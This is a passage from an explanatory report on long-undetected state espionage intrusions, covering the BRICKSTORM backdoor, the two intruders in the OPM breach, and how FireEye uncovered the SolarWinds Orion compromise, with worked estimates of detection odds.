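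Some defenders found signs of these intrusions when they looked. Help Net Security's *China-linked hackers exploited Dell zero-day since 2024 (CVE-2026-22769)* (2026) describes how a group related to UNC5221 had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. Mandiant's investigators discovered the flaw after they noticed backup systems communicating with servers the intruders controlled. Several of Mandiant's customers found the BRICKSTORM malware by scanning their backups for it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Stack, a technology news site, that he expected many organizations that searched to find the group had been inside their systems for some time.

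Mandiant recommends measures against all five causes. It publishes no prices, so the costs in this table are inferences from what each measure involves.

| What hides the intruder | What Mandiant recommends | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines without EDR | List every appliance, watch its network traffic and block the connections it doesn't need | Staff time, and outages when someone blocks a connection that mattered |
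| Real passwords | Require a second login step and give each account only the access it needs | Slower work for employees and more requests to the help desk |
| The system's own tools | Search administrators' records regularly for unusual actions | Analysts' time, most of it spent on innocent actions |
| Deleted or altered logs | Send logs to a central store at once, and raise an alert when a machine stops sending | Another system to run and protect |
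| Short log retention | Keep the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year | About four times the storage of 90 days |

How long a search takes depends heavily on how well the analysts know what they are looking for. Suppose that administrators copy 2,000 virtual machines a year and an intruder copies two. At ten minutes each, checking every copy takes one analyst about 334 hours, or eight weeks of work. The analyst could instead check only copies of sensitive servers that disappeared within an hour. If 20 of the legitimate copies and both of the intruder's fit that description, checking them takes less than four hours. Yoder and colleagues recommend this kind of filter, although an intruder who reads the advice can evade it by leaving the copies in place for a week.

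Some gaps would remain even if a victim did all of this. One of the backdoors in Taiwan let its users run commands from the login screen without creating a login record, so a central store would have no such record to preserve. A year of logs would also cover only about a tenth of Velvet Ant's stay.

Removing intruders can be risky too. Sygnia warned that a mistake in replacing the altered login programs could lock administrators out of their own machines and, in critical infrastructure, stop production. Its team therefore prepared different packages for different systems, tested them first and planned how to reverse each change. In the VerdantBamboo case, the intruders returned after the first cleanup. They used stolen administrator passwords to enter through an exposed firewall and put a new backdoor on another storage device, according to VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM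 malware to hide on firewalls*.

While one victim was still investigating, intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor prepared for eviction by installing a new copy of it on an internal server. A timer kept this copy from contacting them until a date months later, so anyone who checked the network traffic just after the cleanup would have seen nothing from it.

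## Finding one intruder and missing another: the OPM breach

A cleanup can also fail because nobody has noticed a second intruder in the network. In May 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) expelled a group it had been watching for two months. Another group remained in the network and over the next ten months copied background files on 21.5 million people, personnel records on 4.2 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million.

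Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the oversight committee of the US House of Representatives, which spent a year interviewing the people involved and collecting internal documents, some under subpoena. The committee's Republican majority and Democratic minority disagreed mainly about who was to blame.

### Why a foreign service would want the files

OPM carries out background checks for much of the federal government. Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long form about their lives, which also names relatives and friends. ODNI, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, says in its *Cyber Aware Case Study* that the files include information about mental health consultations, illegal drug use, alcohol abuse and money troubles. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the National Security Agency, called the material "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence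 service". A spy agency could search it for officials with debts or secrets, and for citizens of its own country among their friends.

The stolen files can expose even people who aren't in them. Krebs on Security (2016), a news site about computer crime, explained that the CIA ran its own background checks instead of using OPM. A foreign service could therefore compare an American embassy's staff with the files, and a supposed diplomat without a file might well be a CIA officer.

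### Two intruders at once

Most of the dates below come from the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events*. The committee's staff called the two groups Hacker X1 and Hacker X2.

| Date | What the intruders did | What OPM knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2012 | Someone gained access to the network | Nothing |
| November 2013 | X1 left its earliest known trace | Nothing |
| December 2013 | Earliest known trace of the activity behind the later thefts of personal data | Nothing |
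| March 20, 2014 | X1 was copying data out of the network | An outsider had warned of X1 |
| May 7, 2014 | X2 logged in as a contractor and installed a backdoor | Only X1 |
| May 27, 2014 | X1 lost its access | Thought the intruder was gone |
| July–August 2014 | X2 copied the background files | Nothing about X2 |
| December 2014 | X2 copied personnel records from an Interior Department data center | Nothing about X2 |
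| About March 26, 2015 | X2 copied the fingerprints | Nothing about X2 |
| April 15, 2015 | X2's malware was still on OPM's servers | Found X2 |

OPM learned about X1 from US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, after a third party spotted data leaving the network. OPM and US-CERT decided to watch X1 to find out what it wanted. According to the committee's timeline, during this period X1 copied documents about the systems that held the background files. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, placed the theft before the warning, according to Dark Reading (2016). One witness thought some of the documents might contain the names of accounts and machines, which would help anyone who came back for the files themselves.

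In May OPM saw X1 install keystroke-recording software on the workstations of several database administrators. OPM decided that X1 was getting too close to the background files, and on May 27 it expelled the intruder in an operation it called the "Big Bang".

X2 had installed its backdoor 20 days earlier, while OPM was watching its network unusually closely. It used the OPM login of an employee at KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that 99% of users needed only a password at the time. It is unclear how X2 got the employee's password. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, said he had seen no evidence that his company was responsible, and that the employee had been working on an OPM system.

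### A successful eviction and the wrong conclusion

At the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), Ann Barron-DiCamillo, the head of US-CERT, said the response team concluded on May 28, 2014, that "the malicious actor in question from that event" was no longer on the network. The committee's timeline also counts the expulsion of X1 as a success. But the team's conclusion covered only X1, and OPM had little evidence about whether anyone else was on the network.

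Finding X1 should have made OPM more worried about other intruders. Suppose two spy groups, A and B, target the same 1,000 agencies. Half of the agencies have weak defenses, and each group gets into 40% of these. The other half have strong defenses, and each group gets into only 4%. Group B is then inside 220 agencies, or 22%. Now suppose every agency with group A inside finds it and throws it out. Of these 220 agencies, 200 have weak defenses and 20 have strong ones, and group B is inside about 81 of them, or 37%. Having had one intruder is a sign of weak defenses, and removing that intruder doesn't remove any others.

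These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the groups act independently. The committee's majority thought X1 and X2 were "likely connected and possibly coordinated". If they were, a second intruder would be even more likely.

Barron-DiCamillo testified that after the Big Bang, OPM made a concerted effort from that summer on to follow US-CERT's recommendations. One of the recommended tools later helped to find X2. But X2 moved faster than OPM. In June 2014 it opened a remote session to sensitive servers that supported background checks, and by June 23 it had reached the mainframe that stored the files.

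The majority argued that OPM could have delayed or limited the theft by requiring a second login step as soon as it knew what the intruders were after. This seems right, since Barron-DiCamillo said the second step cut off X2's access once OPM introduced it.

### The fake antivirus file

In April 2015 OPM's security staff noticed an unfamiliar certificate, a digital credential used to set up encrypted connections, in traffic to opmsecurity.org. Somebody had registered the official-looking domain in April 2014 as "Steve Rogers", the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America. OPM could see the certificate because it had installed hardware to improve its security.

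Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer in OPM's security operations center, traced the traffic to malware on two servers. The malware was beaconing, meaning it regularly contacted a machine its owners controlled for instructions. The last known beacon dates from March 2015, so he was probably working from logs. The malware was in a file disguised as part of McAfee, a common antivirus program. OPM didn't use McAfee, and Saulsbury told the committee that at that point he was "100 percent certain" the file was malware.

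OPM recognized the intrusion within about a day of detecting it, unlike the invented engine company, whose analyst had a plausible innocent explanation for the alert. X2 had tried to provide such an explanation by disguising its malware as McAfee software. OPM did not use McAfee, but the disguise might have worked at an agency that did.

Working out the extent of the breach took longer. OPM installed a security product from Cylance on about 13,000 machines. Cylance's president, Stuart McClure, told Dark Reading that the product found more than 2,000 pieces of malware and two different Chinese groups. Finding two groups raises some doubt about whether the 2014 expulsion was complete, although malware can remain on a machine after the intruders who put it there have lost access. US-CERT used what OPM had found to search other agencies, and so discovered the intrusion at the Interior Department's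 data center. OPM concluded on April 23 that there had been a major theft of personnel records, but it did not reach the same conclusion about the background files until May 20.

### Did CyTech find it first?

OPM found the malware five or six days before CyTech Services, a small security vendor, found it on April 21, 2015. In June, however, the Wall Street Journal reported a claim that CyTech had discovered the breach while demonstrating its product at OPM.

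Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, set out the evidence in a letter published by the House Oversight Committee (2016). Two US-CERT reports date OPM's discovery to April 15 and 16. On April 17, OPM's head of security operations, Jeff Wagner, emailed his boss that Cylance was coming in to help because its tool had found the malware. Saulsbury also testified that OPM already knew about everything CyTech found.

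In Nextgov's *The Puzzle of When the OPM Hack Was Discovered* (2016), CyTech's chief executive, Ben Cotton, argued that an organization would very rarely let malware run for a week after discovering it, and questioned whether noticing traffic to an unknown domain counts as discovering a breach. But OPM had deliberately left X1 in place for 68 days the year before, and its chief information officer, Donna Seymour, testified that OPM let CyTech run its scan to see whether its product would find the same malware. Saulsbury had also identified the malicious file, which is much stronger evidence of a breach than traffic to an unknown domain.

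CyTech Services' press release *House Oversight and Government Reform Committee Releases Comprehensive Report* (2016) quotes the majority's finding that CyTech "discovered" malware and that no evidence shows it knew of the incident beforehand. This fits Cummings's account, since CyTech could have discovered the malware independently without being first. CyTech then helped determine the scope of the incident by collecting copies of memory and hard drives.

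### Three lengths for one breach

The best estimate is that spies had been getting into OPM for about 33 months, from the first known access in July 2012 to April 15, 2015, when OPM found the malware that revealed that access. This may not be the dwell time of either group, because the committee's timeline doesn't attribute the 2012 access to X1 or X2. If it was X1, the group was detected in March 2014, after about 20 months. The access could also have begun before July 2012, since that date comes only from malware that investigators found in 2015.

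X2 gained its foothold on May 7, 2014, and OPM detected it 343 days later. This is the most useful figure for judging OPM's defenses, because OPM already knew during that time that spies were after its background files. The figure may still be too low, since the December 2013 trace suggests that X2 had been active for about 16 months when OPM found it.

The intruders stole the background files roughly eight months before detection (227 to 288 days, depending on when in July or August 2014 they copied them). For the people in the files, this is the most important interval, because they had no reason yet to take precautions. OPM needed five weeks after detection to establish that the files had been taken, and it told the public on July 9, 2015. According to the House Oversight Committee majority's report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the government finished the first round of notifying victims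 only in December 2015, about 16 months after the theft.

### What OPM told the public

OPM did not announce the X1 intrusion. The New York Times revealed it on July 9, 2014, almost four months after US-CERT's warning. In Associated Press' *Chinese hackers hit US personnel networks* (2014), White House spokeswoman Caitlin Hayden said the administration had never advocated making all intrusions public and had no reason to believe that employees' personal information had been compromised. In a July 11 notice, OPM (2014) said that neither it nor US-CERT had identified any loss of personally identifiable information, and that employees didn't need to do anything.

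OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, went further in a television interview on July 21, saying there had been no breach in security and "no information that was lost". Chaffetz read this back to her at the 2015 hearing and called it a lie. She replied that she had meant personally identifiable information. Seymour confirmed that the intruders had taken manuals and outdated security documents, and agreed that this was a security breach.

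Archuleta's statement was false as worded, and OPM had known since March 2014 that data was leaving its network. The narrower claim in the July 11 notice probably reflected what investigators had found, but their evidence was poor. OPM had only started logging traffic in and out of the background-check system in March 2014. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the United States would probably never know what the intruders touched for about 17 months from July 2012. X2 was also copying the background files in the summer of 2014, though there is no sign that Archuleta knew.

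The majority concluded that OPM had "misled Congress and the public to diminish the damage", as quoted by Federal News Network. It also accused Seymour of making false statements to Congress, according to FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). It complained, too, that OPM had called the 2014 and 2015 breaches unrelated. The majority connected them because they had the same target and were similar in sophistication and timing, as quoted in Associated Press' *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (2016). Two groups working separately for the same government could easily share all three, so OPM may have been wrong about this without being dishonest.

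Beth Cobert, OPM's acting director when the report came out, replied that it did not fully reflect where the agency stood. She pointed to new staff and the second login step, but these don't answer the charge about what OPM had said in 2014. Cummings defended Seymour in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), saying that the evidence didn't support Chaffetz's reasons for demanding her resignation and that OPM had caught the spies with tools she had deployed. He also blamed weak security requirements for contractors. These are reasonable points about who deserves blame for the breach, but they don't make the television statement true.

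### The people affected and later use of the data

The 21.5 million people in the background files included 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and other members of their households. Some were also among the 4.2 million people whose personnel records X2 took, so adding the two figures counts them twice. Dark Reading put the total at more than 22 million. All 5.6 million people whose fingerprints X2 copied were in the background files.

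Fortune (2015) reported that the FBI's director, James Comey, was among the victims. It also reported that Director of National Intelligence James Clapper and other officials had implicated China, though this was unconfirmed at the time. The majority's report linked the breaches to Axiom and Deep Panda, two groups that security companies associate with China, but Chaffetz declined to name a country.

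Little is publicly known about how anyone has used the data. The clearest reported consequence is that the CIA withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs on Security. The withdrawal was a precaution in case China compared embassy staff lists with the stolen files, and doesn't show that China had done so. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, expected the data to stay useful until the people in it "age off".

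Krebs on Security also passed on a question from someone in the US intelligence community. If the intruders could copy files unnoticed for so long, could they also have changed some, and given clearances to people working for them? Krebs had not heard a good answer by September 2016.

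## The SolarWinds compromise and how FireEye uncovered it

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software helps organizations manage their networks. In February 2020, intruders began adding a backdoor to updates for its product Orion, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered updates. This was a supply-chain compromise, which means reaching victims by tampering with a product or supplier they trust.

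Nobody found the backdoor for almost nine months. FireEye, a security company that owned Mandiant at the time, discovered it in December 2020 while investigating how somebody had broken into its own network.

### Why customers trusted an Orion update

Orion lets administrators check every server, firewall and printer in a network from one screen, so it needs access to nearly all of them. CISA's alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* says that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges". An intruder who controlled the Orion server could therefore skip much of the slow work of collecting passwords.

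Like most software companies, SolarWinds digitally signs its updates. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and changing one character of the file makes the signature invalid. A customer's computer can therefore confirm that an update came from SolarWinds and that nobody altered it after it was signed. The intruders added the backdoor before SolarWinds signed the update, so the signature was valid and the check did not detect the change.

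Customers also had good reason to install updates quickly, because updates repair the flaws that intruders exploit. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Senator Marco Rubio said the most insidious part of the operation was that it had hijacked the standard advice to update promptly. The advice was still sound, because avoiding the backdoor by waiting would have meant holding back every update for almost nine months and leaving known flaws open the whole time. CISA's alert about the compromise recommends installing later Orion updates within 48 hours of release.

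### From first access to clean-up

SolarWinds doesn't know exactly when or how the intruders got in. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, a post from January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gave the day as September 4. About four months later, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the intruders had been in the company's systems, including its email, for at least nine months before October 2019, which puts the first access in January 2019 or earlier. The company suspects that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed a password, or tricked an employee.

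The intruders spent those months stealing passwords and studying how SolarWinds made its software, and then they ran a test. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, the security firm that SolarWinds hired to investigate, traced the first trial code to September 12, 2019. According to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the code only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reported that an Orion release in October carried the trial changes to customers and that the tests continued through November.

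By inserting harmless code first, the intruders could test at little risk whether anybody at SolarWinds compared the finished product with what its programmers had written. Nobody noticed the code. If somebody had, the intruders would have lost their access, but the backdoor would have stayed secret because SolarWinds had not yet seen it.

The intruders then added the backdoor in February 2020. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build server turns it into the program that customers run. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a tool that the intruders left on the build server. Whenever the server began to build Orion, the tool swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build. Programmers who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, because the intruders never altered that copy. The tool also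 checked that the file it was replacing was the exact one it expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led the programmers to look for the cause.

The tool's build date is February 20, 2020, the same day SolarWinds says the intruders began inserting the backdoor. FireEye later named the backdoor SUNBURST. SolarWinds signed one altered file on March 24 and released the affected versions to customers between March and June.

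In June the intruders removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems, six months before anyone discovered it. Their reason is unknown, but they already had more potential victims than they could use, and each further build gave programmers another chance to notice something.

SolarWinds learned of the compromise from FireEye on December 12, 2020, about 23 months after the earliest access it can infer. The company found that the intruders had created and moved files that it believes contained source code for Orion and other products, but it could not determine their actual contents.

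### Why nobody noticed the backdoor

After a customer installed the update, the backdoor did nothing for 12 to 14 days, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). (Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told the Senate it was 11 days.) An administrator who tested the update for a week would have seen normal behavior, and would have had little reason to suspect the update if an odd connection appeared two weeks after installation.

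The backdoor sent the intruders messages that imitated a format Orion used for its own traffic, and it stored the information it collected in Orion's settings files. The intruders gave their machines names copied from the victim's network and mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. For American victims, using domestic addresses also kept the traffic away from the National Security Agency, which is not allowed to monitor networks inside the United States. The government's detection system, Einstein, recognized only known threats and did not scan software updates.

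Security software on the Orion server didn't help much. The backdoor ran with the highest level of access and first checked for security products, nearly 50 of them according to Mandia, including FireEye's. If it found certain analysis tools, it stopped and tried again later. It switched other products off. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told the senators that his company's software would have recorded such tampering, but he acknowledged that someone with administrator access can do almost anything on a machine.

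The intruders also left most of their potential victims alone. The backdoor's first message identified the organization it was in, and the reply could either keep it running or shut it down permanently. This restraint probably did a lot to keep the operation secret. Suppose that an organization has a 0.1% chance of finding the backdoor if the intruders use it there, and no chance otherwise. If they had used it on all 18,000 customers, the chance that none would find it is 0.999^18,000, or about one in 66 million. With 100 victims, the chance is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The 0.1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each victim's chances are independent, but the difference is so large that neither assumption matters much.

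Even at the chosen victims, the intruders used the backdoor only briefly, to steal passwords and the digital keys that prove who a user is. They then logged in as employees and often deleted the backdoor. From then on, as Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee, the only sign of the intrusion was somebody logging in as one of his employees, most of whom were working from home because of the pandemic.

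A simple precaution, running Orion on a server without an internet connection, would have stopped the intrusions at the first step, because the server could not have contacted the intruders. Orion doesn't need a connection to work. Senator Ron Wyden said the Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on such a server, and he asked why other agencies hadn't. Mandia answered that firewalls are sound in theory but cumbersome in practice, and that none had ever stopped his company's red teams, which run more than 600 tests a year.

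That is good evidence about firewalls in general, but Wyden was asking about one server that didn't need to reach the outside world. SolarWinds later confirmed that the backdoor could not have affected customers who isolated that server. Senator Richard Burr's objection, that a capable state will get past basic precautions, is stronger. Isolating Orion would have closed one route, and the same intruders also got into organizations that didn't use Orion.

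### How many victims?

News stories about the compromise use several figures, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| About 33,000 | Customers who had Orion |
| Up to 18,000 | Customers who downloaded an altered version |
| Fewer than 100 | Customers whom the intruders hacked through the backdoor |
| About 100 | Private companies affected by the whole campaign, including by other routes |
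| 9 | US federal agencies affected by the campaign |

The first two figures come from a December 14, 2020 SolarWinds filing, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. SolarWinds counted the 18,000 customers from its download records, so the figure includes some who never installed the update and others who installed it on a server without internet access. The company complained that the press had mistaken the figure for the number of customers hacked.

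SolarWinds used a sample of DNS data, the records of computers looking up internet addresses, to estimate how many customers were actually hacked. The data suggest that fewer than 100 customers, or about one in 180 of those who downloaded the update, had servers that communicated with the intruders' machines. SolarWinds has an interest in a low number, but its estimate is consistent with the government's.

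Mandia told the senators that the backdoor had "compromised" over 17,000 companies, by which he meant every company that had received it. He compared most of them to a house where a burglar has cracked open a window but not yet gone in. All of the companies still had to check whether anyone had entered their networks.

Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, announced the figures of about 100 companies and nine agencies in February 2021. They include victims the intruders reached without using Orion, such as by guessing passwords. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, cited a Wall Street Journal report that as many as 30% of the victims had no connection to SolarWinds. If that share applies to Neuberger's 109 organizations, the intruders reached about 76 of them through Orion, which fits SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100.

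The agencies NPR listed include the Treasury, Justice and Energy departments, the Pentagon, and CISA, whose job is to protect federal networks. In April 2021 SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, put the number of government agencies at about a dozen, so the count of nine may be slightly too low.

Even these totals took two months to compile, partly because nobody could see all the victims. Microsoft identified 60 among its customers, 82% of them outside government, but it could see the intruders only once they reached its cloud services. Its president, Brad Smith, said that its contracts with federal agencies barred it from telling one part of the government that another had been hacked. Microsoft had to ask each agency to pass the news on. Some private victims may never have found out they were hacked, and those that did had no general duty to report it, so some may have kept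 quiet.

### The second phone

*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021), written for two House committees, describes how FireEye discovered the intrusion. FireEye's employees logged in with a password and a code sent to their phone. In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive one employee's codes.

Someone on the security team called the employee about the alert, and the employee had not registered another phone. The alert could easily have been explained away, because people often register new devices when a popular phone comes out, as Mandia noted. FireEye recognized the intrusion after that one call, while the invented engine company took 151 days from detection and needed a warning from a government agency.

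Mandia told NPR that his first briefing reminded him of Russian intruders he had investigated for the US Air Force in the 1990s, and that he called a board meeting the same day. FireEye assigned about 100 people to the investigation. They found that the intruders had targeted particular employees, mostly those who worked with the government, and had searched their documents for keywords. The intruders had also stolen the tools that FireEye's red teams use.

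On December 8, FireEye announced that a state had broken into its network and taken the tools. It published more than 500 countermeasures to help others recognize or block the tools. As of Mandia's statement in February 2021, nobody had reported an attack that used them.

FireEye still didn't know how the intruders had got in. Its investigators followed every lead they had and found the earliest trace of the intruders on the server that ran Orion. That didn't prove that Orion was the way in, because an intruder could have reached the server from another machine and deleted the earlier traces. But the investigators had run out of other explanations, so they decided to take Orion apart.

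FireEye's investigators had only the finished program, so they had to decompile it, which means turning machine instructions back into code a specialist can read. The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and the analysis produced over a million lines of code, in which they found the backdoor. Mandia told the senators that Orion was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion".

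On Saturday, December 12, FireEye called Tim Brown, SolarWinds' head of security, and told him his company had shipped malicious code. Reporters had already heard about it, and Mandia thought he had about a day before the story broke. FireEye published its findings on December 13, including technical signs that other organizations could search for. The same day, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion machines.

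FireEye also worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, an internet domain company, to disable the backdoor using its own shutdown feature. By December 15, any copy that tried to contact the intruders got a reply that triggered the shutdown. This did not stop intruders who had already switched to using stolen passwords.

Mandia is the main witness to what happened inside FireEye, so the agreement between his written statement, Senate testimony and NPR interview is not independent confirmation. Other sources support his account of the later steps. Brown described the Saturday call from his side, SolarWinds gives the same date for it, and CrowdStrike separately found the tool on the build server. No source contradicts the story of the phone, which isn't especially flattering for a security company because it means the intruders had got past everything else.

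### The attribution to Russia

On April 15, 2021, the US government attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and announced sanctions. Russia denied any involvement.

The public evidence linking the breach to Russia is mostly about how the intruders behaved. FireEye compared the technical traces with 17 years of its own cases and found no match, and neither Microsoft nor the US intelligence agencies had seen the internet addresses before. The targeting did look familiar. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* lists careful data collection, specific keyword searches and the type of breach as factors in FireEye's conclusion. Mandia told the senators that the case did not look much like Chinese, North Korean or Iranian espionage and was most consistent with Russian behavior.

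Smith went further, saying that Microsoft had substantial evidence pointing to the SVR and none pointing anywhere else. Kurtz said CrowdStrike could not corroborate the attribution to Russia but had no information to suggest it was wrong. Meyers had hoped to find a comment or a name in a foreign language in the code, but the intruders had removed all such traces.

Similar behavior is weaker evidence than a technical match, because another intelligence service could copy it. The government may have had better evidence that it didn't publish. Mandiant had been tracking the intruders under a temporary label, and in May 2022 it concluded that they were APT29, its name for a Russian espionage group it had followed for years. The attribution to the SVR is very probably correct, although outsiders can't check all the evidence for it.

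### Luck and skill

FireEye did not notice the backdoor when it arrived, even though its business was finding such things. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reports that the intruders spent "several months" in the company's network. FireEye discovered them because they registered a phone.

The intruders may not have needed a phone. CISA's alert describes how the same group forged the digital tokens that prove a user has already logged in, which let it read mail without entering a code. In a case Volexity investigated, the group used a stolen secret key to get past the code. It is unclear whether either method would have worked on this account. But the group had methods that were harder to detect, and FireEye was lucky that the intruders used one it had an alert for.

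They also chose to break into FireEye in the first place. A security company is an attractive target, since it holds attack tools and knows a lot about how investigators track foreign spies. It is also full of people who are good at catching intruders. Suppose that the group had 100 victims, and that 99 of them each had a 0.1% chance of finding the backdoor, while FireEye had a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them would find it is then

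1 − 0.999^99 × 0.8 ≈ 28%.

Without FireEye on the list, the chance of discovery would have been about 9%. These chances are invented too, but FireEye was surely far more likely than most victims to find the backdoor, so including FireEye could easily have doubled or tripled the risk to the operation.

FireEye's skill lay in how it responded to the alert, treating the strange phone as a sign of something bigger. A less suspicious analyst could have assumed that the employee had bought a new phone. A competent but busy team might have called the employee, removed the strange phone, changed the password and closed the case, which would have left the intruders with their other ways in. FireEye had already installed the software needed to reconstruct an intruder's actions, and it could take about 100 experienced investigators off other work without asking a client to pay for them.

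Two other security firms, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks, had each traced suspicious activity to Orion earlier in 2020, but neither found the backdoor. FireEye was willing to spend thousands of hours on the investigation and had people who could interpret the results. Few of the other victims could have done the same. According to Mandia, most didn't know anything was wrong until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

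FireEye also had to choose to disclose what it had found. Warner pointed out that it had come forward without being required to, and asked, if it had not, "would we still be in the dark today?" In *SolarWinds*, an interview by the security company Recorded Future, the company's own head of security said he wasn't sure the country would be fully aware of the compromise without FireEye.

Senator Susan Collins put much the same question to Mandia, who thought that somebody would have uncovered the campaign eventually. He said that none of the government officials he called were surprised, because people had already sensed that something was wrong on certain networks. His answer deserves some credence because it made his own company look less important. But he also said that nobody could find the cause until FireEye put the pieces together, and a vague suspicion can last for years.

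The intrusion would also have become harder to trace with time. Orion versions released after June 2020 did not contain the backdoor, so a customer who kept installing updates would probably have overwritten it without knowing it was there. The intruders were deleting their tools as they went, and 90-day logs from an April 2020 installation would have expired by August. Somebody might still have discovered the intruders in 2021 or 2022, from a stolen password or another careless login, but would have had much less chance of tracing them to Orion or warning the other victims.

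## How organizations explain away evidence of espionage

The US Justice Department noticed the Orion intrusion in late May 2020, more than six months before FireEye did. It suspected the right server and got help from Mandiant and Microsoft, but nobody found the backdoor. At least two security companies also encountered the campaign that year without realizing how large it was.

The organizations in this section noticed that something was wrong but didn't find the cause, unlike most SolarWinds customers, who missed the backdoor because nothing they looked at seemed wrong.

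### What counts as explaining away

An organization explains away evidence when someone notices a sign of an intrusion, but people accept a harmless or less serious explanation and stop investigating. The invented engine company did this with its 3 a.m. login. A company also does this when it finds a spy's program on one laptop, blames an ordinary criminal and wipes the laptop. It has recognized the intrusion but badly underestimated it.

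An organization has not explained away evidence if its investigators give up because the logs they need to reach a conclusion have expired, or if it understands the intrusion but keeps quiet about it.

The phrase "explain away" is a little unfair, because people only use it when the explanation turned out to be wrong. Analysts correctly dismiss most odd logins for the same reasons, and nobody writes about it. So it is fair to judge the missed intrusions only by what people knew at the time.

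### The Justice Department's trial server

*SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a Wired article that relied on unnamed sources. According to the article, the US Justice Department was running a trial version of Orion and noticed the server communicating with an unfamiliar machine on the internet. It asked Mandiant whether somebody had hacked the server. The investigators suspected that hackers had broken into it directly, possibly through a flaw in Orion, and asked SolarWinds for help. SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw in their code. The two sides stopped communicating in July with the traffic still unexplained, and the department bought Orion a month later.

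A software flaw was a sensible first guess, because intruders routinely exploit flaws and rarely tamper with a supplier's updates. The engineers' answer may well have been honest, since the intruders never altered the stored source code.

But when the engineers found no flaw, the investigators should have taken other explanations more seriously. Suppose they initially thought that a flaw was 90% likely and tampering 10% likely, and that the engineers had a 60% chance of finding a flaw if there was one. After the search found nothing, their estimate of the chance of tampering should have risen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 22%. The department bought the product, which suggests that it took the failed search as reassurance, although the buyers may not have been the people who investigated the software.

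Mandiant belonged to FireEye at the time, so the company that found the backdoor in December had already investigated an affected server in the spring. Lack of skill can't fully explain why it missed the backdoor then. In December, FireEye was investigating a theft from its own network and had about 100 people working on it.

The Department of Justice later said that on December 24, 2020, it had learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" linked to SolarWinds. Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’* treats this as an attempt to hide the earlier discovery. The statement was about access to the department's email, so it could be literally true, but it did not disclose that the department had seen suspicious Orion traffic seven months earlier.

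### The think tank and the blocked download

Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) describes three intrusions by the same group at one American think tank. The first went undetected for several years. After losing that access, the intruders returned through a flaw in the mail server, and then again in June and July 2020 through SolarWinds' Orion software. Volexity, the security firm that handled all three cases, noticed suspicious administrator commands on the mail system in July and confirmed that someone was copying particular people's email. It concluded that the intruders had probably got in through the Orion server, but couldn't tell how they had taken control of it. Several restarts had erased the evidence in the machines' memory before Volexity arrived, and the intruders had been wiping logs.

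Volexity recognized the intrusion and never accepted a harmless cause, so the problem was mostly a lack of evidence. Its decision not to contact SolarWinds is harder to defend. The firm said it was not in a position to report the circumstances of the breach because it didn't fully understand them. But the Justice Department's exchange with SolarWinds ended that same month, and even a vague email about a suspicious Orion server at an unrelated customer might have kept that inquiry going. Volexity couldn't have known this, which is a reason to report suspicions routinely, even when they are only partly understood.

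At Palo Alto Networks (2020), a larger security company, software blocked an attempt to download Cobalt Strike onto one of its Orion servers. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for red teams that real intruders also use. The company isolated the server, investigated, and updated its products to recognize the same signs on its customers' systems. "We thought this was an isolated incident," its chief executive wrote after FireEye's announcement.

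That was a better response than most victims managed. But once the software had blocked the download, the company was under less pressure to find out why a network management server had tried to fetch a hacking tool. It didn't say what cause it had settled on. Its account also comes from a post promoting the product that blocked the download, so the company was unlikely to dwell there on what its investigation missed.

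### What the SEC alleged about SolarWinds

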